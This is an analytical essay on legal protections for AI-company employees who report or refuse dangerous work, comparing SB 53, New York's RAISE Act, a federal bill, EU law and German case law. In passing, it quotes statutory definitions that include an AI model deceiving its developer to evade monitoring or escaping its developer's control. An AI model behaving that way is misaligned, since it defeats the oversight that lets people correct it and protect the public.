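These sections apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

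Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list may already have been too short, since it omitted Anthropic, which had told lawmakers in 2025 that the bill would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". It is probably too short by now, because developers keep training larger models.

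Within these companies, section 1107.1 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
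- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover anyone who works on information security, because the law's list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of model weights. On a narrower reading, they cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but courts may have to decide. An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties is in a weaker position, even if she is the first to notice a danger. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them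 to look for dangerous behavior in models.

### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. In either case, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

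- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it leaves out a cyberattack directed by a human, however large, and hundreds of deaths that occur in separate incidents. The act also excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward the $1 billion.

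Another exclusion covers risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that lawful government activity can be deadly, as nuclear tests in Nevada were. The exclusion matters more because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all announced partnerships with the Defense Department in 2025. It is unclear how far the exclusion extends to a company's own work for an agency, such as training a model that the military will use. The exclusion limits only reports about danger, so a covered employee on a military project may still report that the company broke the transparency rules.

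The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The word "strictly" suggests that a company would have to show that it could not obey both the act and the contract. A contract that requires secrecy about a classified project might meet that test, and an employee on such a project may not be allowed to see the contract.

An employee who reports a violation of the transparency rules does not have to show how many people might die. Under those rules, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must not make materially false statements about such risks, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Employees who are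 not "covered" may also report violations of these rules, under section 1102.5.

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect an employee who goes to the press. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this matters little because the federal one would count as a federal authority anyway. The more serious uncertainty is whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

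### Secrecy agreements, internal reports and court orders

Companies can silence employees without dismissing them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing staff would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making a protected report. It also forbids contracts that prevent these employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, but a company may still restrict public criticism.

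Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each employee a written notice every year. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

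An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a sincere employee without good grounds could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified her. The company could easily do so if only a few people have access to the channel, and the act does not explicitly prohibit it from trying.

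The burdens of proof are the same as for a claim under section 1102.5, so the employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. A judge may order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

The most useful remedy is a temporary injunction, a court order that can keep an employee in the job while the case continues. The employee need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. If the judge grants the order, an appeal does not suspend it. Alphonse Maddin, the truck driver who left his frozen trailer, waited seven and a half years for reinstatement, so a quick order could be worth more than eventual damages. But the order cannot stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct,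 and a company would probably argue that refusing an assignment is unrelated to reporting a danger.

Luskin notes that the act does not spell out permanent remedies such as back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it allows companies to require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Luskin also asks whether employees can still bring the judge-made claim for wrongful discharge. They almost certainly can, because the act says that it does not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. The Institute for Law & AI makes a stronger criticism, that the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. By comparison, a large frontier developer can face up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules.

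### The missing refusal clause

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees for "disclosing" information but does not mention refusing work. If a covered employee warns her manager that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and then declines to prepare the model for release, the section prohibits the company from punishing her for the warning but not from firing her for the refusal.

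Lawmakers took much of section 1107.1 from section 1102.5, and its burdens of proof from section 1102.6, but they left out subdivision (c) of section 1102.5, which protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. The published list of late cuts to the bill does not mention a refusal clause, so lawmakers do not appear to have included one and then removed it in negotiations.

A California court would probably reject the argument that refusing an assignment is a way of disclosing under SB 53, although the Louisiana Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in the case of the diluted sewage samples. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, which helps the employee a little. But the California legislature wrote separate clauses for disclosure and refusal in section 1102.5, and the Court of Appeal set different tests for them in *Nejadian*. A court would probably conclude that the legislature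 would have mentioned refusal in SB 53 if it had meant to protect it.

SB 53 explicitly leaves section 1102.5 intact for covered employees and everyone else (section 1107.1, subdivision (j)). Any employee may therefore refuse to take part in an actual violation of SB 53, such as publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The act thus indirectly expands the range of orders that employees can lawfully refuse.

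This indirect protection is limited because SB 53 mostly regulates what developers publish and report, and does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and employees could have relied on that ban when refusing to help with a release. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Losing the ban probably matters more to employees who want to refuse than any later change to SB 53's whistleblower section.

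### How the bill became narrower

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier AI. Their June 2025 report noted that risky conduct can violate a company's own safety policy without breaking any law, and it suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a wider range of activities. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, the report recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

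Early drafts of SB 53 followed much of this advice and covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, amendments limited the protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, states that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists also include dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

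Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest public defense of the amendments. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. AI developers also wanted to protect their trade secrets and feared that whistleblowers would drag them into public disputes.

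The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even the narrower text unless lawmakers amended it further. They argued that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. In their view, existing law already covered AI and set a clear standard by protecting reports of illegal acts. They also called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. Anthropic supported the bill and listed its "clear whistleblower protections" among the useful requirements.

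### Is the narrow text justified?

SB 53 protects employees' reports only to authorities and to people inside the company. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets would be a good reason to limit disclosures to the press, but the law does not protect those. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports to other parts of government. With these safeguards, a contractor's report seems no more likely to endanger a company's secrets than an employee's.

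Limiting who can report has a practical advantage. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that the people who manage critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge catastrophic risks, so their reports should be better informed. An office with little experience of AI might struggle with hundreds of weak reports. But the same reasoning supports including outside evaluators, whose job is to find dangerous behavior in models.

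The trade groups were right that a rule based on danger is less certain than one based on illegality. Still, New York's courts have been able to apply almost the same phrase for years, though mostly in cases about familiar safety issues such as fire exits and infections. The groups also claimed, wrongly, that existing law already protected employees who report lawful dangers. Section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations. The groups said the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health, but its whistleblower section covers fraud against shareholders.

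SB 53 allows a covered employee to report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Most of the critical safety incidents the act lists require actual harm, but the list determines whose job is covered, not what an employee may report. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far in reporting that the act protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from a narrow exception for predicted catastrophes, as did Luskin in objecting that employees should not have to wait for such dramatic events.

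Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for government transparency, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The act requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee may still have no sensible way to estimate whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 400. The Institute for Law & AI fears that this uncertainty will discourage reports and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. No other state law it examined sets such a threshold.

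Ganz and Koch make a different objection in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that the act puts too much responsibility on individuals. A developer must report an incident after it happens, but one that discovers a specific new danger in a released model has no duty to tell the state before someone is harmed. That leaves employees to give the warning at the risk of their careers. Ganz and Koch would prefer the state to require detailed risk reports from companies, so that fewer employees would need to come forward.

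Ganz and Koch also cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. If those employees are right, reporting may do little good and refusing the work may be their only effective option, but SB 53 protects only reporting. Ganz and Koch see some hope in the Attorney General's plan to hire an AI expert.

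The Attorney General must publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports every year, beginning January 1, 2027. Those figures will show how often employees have used the external channel, but will not include refusals or reports that stayed inside a company.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had broader protections for workers than SB 53. Its employee section protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amendments replaced much of the act with text from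 SB 53 and removed the employee section.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects employees of AI companies, so they lost less than this suggests. It covers refusals as well as disclosures and has no 50-casualty threshold. The people it doesn't cover, such as subcontractors who have employees of their own, lost the most.

Like SB 1047, the original RAISE Act forbade large developers to release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An employee asked to help with such a release could have refused on the ground that it was illegal. The amendments also removed this ban, so she would now have to base her refusal on the danger itself, which section 740 allows but California's section 1102.5 does not.

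The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Individuals cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but an employee would bring a retaliation claim under section 740 instead. From that date, frontier developers in New York and California will face nearly identical transparency rules. An employee who refuses an order to break them will be protected in New York if they reasonably believe the order would violate the rules, but in California only if they can show that it actually would.

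### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect far more people than SB 53 and cover far more subjects:

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | S. 1792 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees of frontier developers with responsibility for critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business |
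| Which dangers can they report? | Catastrophic risks, with a threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion | A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI |
| Which violations can they report? | Violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of any federal law in developing, deploying or using AI |
| Can they report to Congress? | Unclear | Yes |
| What can they recover? | Legal fees and temporary court orders, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages |
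| Can the employer force arbitration? | Not forbidden | No |
| Does it protect refusal? | No | No |

S. 1792 would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days.

Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls this bill the strongest proposal because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that an employee must be concerned about both a danger and the company's failure "to appropriately respond" to it. This makes the protection less certain, because a company could call almost any response appropriate. The bill's reasonable-belief standard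 reduces this problem, since an employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, but deleting the phrase would be simpler.

The bill protects only people who provide information or take part in an investigation or a legal case. If an employee refused an assignment and explained why to a supervisor, the bill would protect the explanation but not the refusal. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting anyone who refuses an order that he or she "reasonably believes" would require violating federal law or a state law on AI.

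The proposed clause is based on the statute for federal employees that Timothy Rainey relied on when he refused to have a subcontractor rehired. That statute protects a refusal only if the order would actually require a violation, while the proposed clause would also protect an AI engineer who was reasonably mistaken about the law. But the clause would still cover only suspected illegality, while the bill's protection for disclosure extends to lawful dangers. An engineer could therefore report a lawful but dangerous release and have no right to refuse to work on it. To close that gap, Congress would need a clause based on danger, like those in the trucking and rail laws.

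In mid-2026, PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed S. 1792 in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025, with no recorded activity there.

### The frontier AI bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to include whistleblower protection in a broader AI law. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, copied most of S. 1792, including double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. The section may also have protected some refusals, apparently through a cross-reference.

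The draft covered "protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' statute, one of which contains that statute's refusal clause. It also protected "carrying out such conduct" with respect to a supervisor. Together, these phrases could protect an AI employee who refuses a supervisor's unlawful order. But the drafting is awkward, and a court could read the reference as covering only information about such conduct. Congress also wrote the refusal clause for government staff. If the sponsors wanted to protect refusal at AI companies, it would have been much safer to say so explicitly.

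The draft would have blocked states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. It could have displaced parts of SB 53, but it preserved state laws of general application and judge-made remedies. The more important protections for an employee who refuses, which are section 1102.5, section 740 and the wrongful-discharge claim from *Tameny*, would therefore have survived.

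In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency reports and independent audits from large AI developers. They left out the draft's whistleblower section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd, because the bill would create a confidential way to report incidents but give employees no protection for using it. The July version would also have overridden the transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Californians who refused to break the new federal rules could still have used section 1102.5, which covers violations of both federal and state law.

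The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. House committees approved 11 other bills on AI or related subjects over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached a vote of the full House.

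## What does European law protect?

European Union law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it covers far more people than California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it doesn't protect employees who refuse to do the work, so they have to rely on national employment law. They are still better protected than employees in the United States, because European employers ordinarily need a reason to dismiss someone, and disobeying an unlawful order is rarely a good reason. German courts sometimes also protect employees who refuse a lawful order on grounds of conscience.

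### The Whistleblower Directive

A directive is an EU law that sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, gave member states until December 2021 to protect people who report breaches of EU law. It covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment, and former workers. People at work who helped with the report are protected too, as are colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish for it. The directive would protect an outside evaluator who tests models for dangerous behavior, whom SB 53 does not cover.

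The directive applies to breaches in a list of areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy, nuclear safety and the security of computer networks. An act that follows the wording of the rules can still be a breach if it defeats their purpose. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. To be protected, people who report a breach need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it, so they do not lose protection over a reasonable mistake. People who knowingly report false information can be penalised. National rules on classified information and lawyers' confidentiality still apply, which could matter to staff on military projects.

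A person can report in three ways:

| Route | When does the directive protect it? | What must the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: a channel that companies with 50 or more workers must set up | Always | Acknowledge the report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months |
| External: a national authority | Always, even if the person did not report internally first | Normally acknowledge it within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
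| Public: the press or the public at large | Only under certain conditions | Nothing |

Someone can use the public route if they have already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit. They can also use it if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little. Under the directive, an engineer who reasonably believed that an unlawful release would cause irreversible harm could in principle go straight to a newspaper. SB 53 has no equivalent route. However, Koivula and Koch warn in a 2025 guide to the directive that member states have implemented this part differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

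The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, a transfer of duties, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. In court, a person who claims retaliation must prove that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the employer acted because of the report, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, an employee must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision before the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

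Member states must also provide full compensation and access to temporary court orders while a case continues. A reporter who reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employers cannot use a contract to remove any of these rights. They also cannot force a reporter into arbitration through an advance agreement, although SB 53 allows this.

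### Infringements of the AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. Before then, a report about AI was legally protected against retaliation only if it also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

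The act creates two sets of duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All these developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a developer has violated Article 55 by inadequately protecting such a model against hackers.

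The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is its most important difference from SB 53, which does not forbid a dangerous release. A European employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can argue that releasing it would be unlawful because the developer has not done enough to reduce the danger. This will often be hard to prove, since the act does not say exactly how much risk reduction is enough, but an employee who reports it needs only reasonable grounds for the claim.

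Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model it has not released. This gap could be large, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them.

The 2026 changes to the AI Act's timetable should make little difference to reports about general-purpose models. They mainly postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a company cannot break those rules until they apply. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

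### Where to report, and how far national law has caught up

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer within the office's remit can report in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

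Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer stronger protection than the AI Office. The directive gives some reason to doubt this, because it protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. It also protects anonymous reporters whom the employer later identifies. But the system is weakest in its national statutes, and a worker who suffers retaliation has to sue under one of them in a national court.

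By July 2025 every member state had a whistleblower law, according to the same guide. The Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement in the breaches they covered and in their measures against retaliation. Member states had not yet added the AI Act to their laws, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated a regulator to receive reports about AI.

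The protection that Article 87 of the AI Act has offered whistleblowers since August 2026 depends on the country. The Act is a regulation, which applies directly without a national statute, but Article 87 refers to the Whistleblower Directive, which normally does not bind private employers until a member state puts it into law. If a country's whistleblower statute covers only breaches of listed laws and the AI Act is not listed, an employee would have to persuade a judge to read the statute broadly. An employee in that position would be wise to get advice before reporting and to look for a second breach, such as one of privacy or product-safety law, that the statute clearly covers.

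### Staff who work outside the European Union

The AI Act applies to developers that put models on the European market, wherever the company is. Most of the people who build those models work outside the EU, and the directive's articles contain no rule about them. Koivula and Koch say the directive protects workers only if EU law governs their working relationship. On their reading, it covers someone who works in Paris on an American contract and someone who works outside the EU on an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship.

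An engineer who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract therefore probably has no protection under the directive. She can still use the AI Office's channel, which is open to anyone with a professional connection to the developer, but anonymity would be her main safeguard. American law might not protect her either, because Section 1102.5 does not cover violations of European rules and SB 53 does not cover reports to the AI Office. If the same facts also suggest a violation of SB 53, she would be safer reporting that violation in California.

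### Reporting but not refusing

The directive does not protect people for refusing an assignment. It defines a report as "the oral or written communication of information on breaches", and retaliation as detrimental treatment "prompted by" a report or public disclosure. Punishing someone only for refusing an order is therefore not retaliation under the directive. Article 21(4) also leaves national law to decide a reporter's liability for "acts or omissions" that are unrelated to the report or were not necessary to reveal the breach. Refusing a task is an omission, and it is hardly ever necessary to reveal a breach.

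An employee who both reports and refuses is in a stronger position than one who only refuses. If the company dismisses her, the court must presume that the report was the reason. The company will answer that it dismissed her for the refusal. It must then prove that the refusal justified the dismissal, which depends largely on whether she had to obey the order.

Telling a supervisor why she is refusing is enough to count as a report in California, but an employee may need to do more under the directive. The directive defines internal reporting broadly enough to include such a conversation, but its conditions for protection refer to the company's reporting channel. If she tells only her manager, the company could argue that she never reported at all. She can rule out that argument by sending the same explanation through the official channel.

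### Unlawful instructions

Employment law in Europe generally requires employees to follow instructions only if they are lawful. In Germany, an employer can decide what work an employee does, and where and when, unless the contract or a statute already settles this. It must use this power reasonably, weighing the employee's interests as well as its own. *Aspekte des Schutzes der Religionsausübung am Arbeitsplatz* (2019), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, also describes section 612a of the Civil Code, which forbids an employer to disadvantage an employee for lawfully exercising a right.

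Under these rules, an employee who refuses an illegal order breaches no duty, because the employer has no power to give it. Where the employer needs a good reason to dismiss her, a justified refusal does not qualify. California's Labor Code also removes the duty to obey illegal orders, but it leaves the employer's power to dismiss in place.

If a company told a German employee to leave a serious incident out of its report to the AI Office, she could refuse because the AI Act requires the report. She would not need a refusal clause or have to show that the law she relied on expresses a fundamental public policy.

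German law gives less protection to employees who are mistaken. An employee who refuses an order because she wrongly thinks it is illegal generally bears the risk of being wrong, much as Patrick Nejadian did in California. Persistently refusing work that the employer was entitled to demand can justify dismissal, in serious cases without notice. The directive would protect her if she reported the order instead, provided her mistake was reasonable. Section 1102.5 makes the same distinction between reporting and refusing, but a German court will also consider how serious the refusal was before it upholds a dismissal.

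### Lawful orders and conscience

The leading German case on refusing lawful work involved researchers who would not help develop a drug because they believed it could be used in nuclear war. The Federal Labor Court decided it on May 24, 1989 (case 2 AZR 285/88). The court started from the constitution, which protects both the employee's conscience and the employer's freedom to run its business, whereas the New Jersey court in Grace Pierce's case had looked for a clear mandate of public policy.

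Under the test in that decision, an employer cannot rely on the contract alone, even when it covers the task. The employer must reconcile the two freedoms, preserving as much of each as possible. The main considerations are how severely the task intrudes on the employee's conscience, how likely the conflict is to recur, and the fact that both sides accepted some limits on their freedom when they signed the contract.

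The court added detail in a 2011 case about a Muslim shop assistant who refused to work in a department store's drinks section because he objected to handling alcohol. Employees must tell the employer about the conflict and explain exactly which duties it rules out. They must also show that it is a real matter of conscience, meaning a serious decision about good and evil that they feel bound to follow. If they do, judges may not ask whether the belief is sensible or important. This is a great advantage over American law for someone who fears a new technology, because the case does not depend on which expert is right about the danger.

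A genuine conflict does not rule out dismissal. GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* notes that the 2011 decision accepted that refusing agreed work may justify it. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the employer has other suitable work to offer. A large company can usually find some, but a small one with a single product may not.

The employer also needs evidence that accommodating the employee would cause real problems. In 2002 the Federal Labor Court ruled that a department store could not dismiss a sales assistant for wearing a headscarf. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the store might have won if it had shown specific disruption or financial losses, but suspicions and fears were not enough.

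### The army tram

The weighing can go against an employee even when nobody doubts his sincerity. The driver in ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), a decision of the Munich labor court, had been officially recognized as a conscientious objector since 1993. His employer, the city's transport company, had covered one of its trams in camouflage colors and an army recruitment slogan. In January 2025 he and two colleagues wrote to the management that they could not in good conscience drive it. The company answered that everyone had to drive the tram assigned to them.

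In May 2025 the driver was rostered to drive the army tram. He took it over, radioed the control room to say he did not want to drive it, and swapped vehicles at the end of the line. The company gave him a written warning. They settled the dispute over the warning, but the company asked the court to declare that he had to drive the tram in future.

The court agreed with the company in May 2026. It accepted that the driver's conflict was real, but thought that an advertisement only marginally affected his pacifism, which centred on refusing to bear arms. The judges gave great weight to the fact that he had been assigned the tram only once in a year and nine months, and said that regular assignments would have required a different assessment. They also considered the burden on the company, which would have had to check the roster every day to accommodate him.

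The judges conceded that the company could easily have made an exception for one driver. They ruled against him because the company would then have had to treat its roughly 5,000 other employees the same way, and more of them might refuse vehicles because of the advertising. This is the weakest part of the decision. Only three drivers had objected in almost two years, and the fear that many others would follow closely resembles the speculation that the Federal Labor Court rejected in the headscarf case. The driver has appealed.

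An engineer in Germany whose daily work is to build a system she believes could kill people would have a better case than the tram driver on both severity and frequency. Her contract could be a bigger problem, because someone who joins a leading AI company knows roughly what it builds, whereas a researcher who joins a drug company has not obviously agreed to help with nuclear war. Her argument would be strongest if the work had changed since she signed, for example because the company had taken on a military project.

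She would also have to present her objection as a moral one. Her belief that a model is likely to cause an accident is a technical judgment. It becomes a matter of conscience only if she feels that contributing to the model would be wrong.

Other countries may set a stricter test for refusing work on grounds of conscience. In OGH (1991), Austria's Supreme Court left open whether employees can refuse on these grounds at all. It said that if they can, they must be following a compelling command that grips the whole personality, and that personal opinions about politics or social justice are not enough.

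## Which refusals at an AI company would be protected today?

In California, an employee of a leading AI company can probably refuse to publish a lie about catastrophic risk, and can refuse to skip a safety test that the company has clearly promised to run. A researcher who refuses lawful work because it might help someone build a weapon is probably unprotected there, but would have a better chance in New York or Germany. These answers come from applying the rules to three invented assignments at an imaginary large frontier developer in California:

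- A manager tells an employee to publish a statement that the company's tests found no sign that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The employee ran the tests and knows that they found clear signs.
- A manager tells an engineer to release a model without a test that the company's published safety framework promises.
- A manager tells a researcher to continue a training run that breaks no law, but that the researcher believes could help someone make a biological weapon.

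In each case, the employee refuses and the company dismisses her for it.

### The false statement

Under SB 53's transparency chapter, frontier developers may not make "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risks that their models pose. The act lists expert-level help with biological weapons as one of those risks, so the manager has ordered the employee to take part in violating a state statute. Section 1102.5(c) protects her refusal. She could probably also sue for wrongful discharge, as Gordon Tameny did after refusing to fix prices, because a ban on misleading the public about mass casualties plainly serves the public. No court appears to have ruled on that yet.

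The statement isn't lawful just because only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties. The company has a better defense in the California Legislature's exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Under *Nejadian*, the employee may have to prove that the exception doesn't apply. Sending the test results to her manager before she refuses would help her, because an executive who has read them will find it hard to claim good faith.

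*Nejadian* also doesn't explain whether a judge or a jury would decide if a statement was false. The California Court of Appeal said in that case that deciding whether an activity would be illegal requires no findings of fact. That may be true when the question is whether something violates a plumbing code, but whether a statement is false depends on the facts. If the company says that the test results were ambiguous, someone must decide what they showed.

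If the employee misread her results and the statement was true, she loses her refusal claim and has to rely on her warning to the manager.

The ban covers only catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. An employee who refused to publish a false claim that a model gives safe medical advice would need to rely on another law, such as a consumer protection law.

### The skipped test

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "comply with" the framework it has published, though it doesn't require any particular test. This is unusual, because courts rarely treat an employer's internal rules as law. Patrick Nejadian lost his case partly because the county's rebuilding guidelines weren't law. Under SB 53, a dangerous order that would otherwise be legal can be unlawful if it violates the company's published framework, and an engineer may then refuse it under section 1102.5(c).

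The protection covers only what a company has promised in its framework. A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews safeguards before a release, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies check their claims. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice.

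Suppose one developer promises to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, while another promises to run whatever tests it considers appropriate. Each then orders an engineer to release an equally dangerous model without the biological weapons test. Only the first company's engineer can say that the order breaks the company's framework. A company that promises less leaves its staff less protected, and its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. The publication rule weakens that incentive a little, since a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

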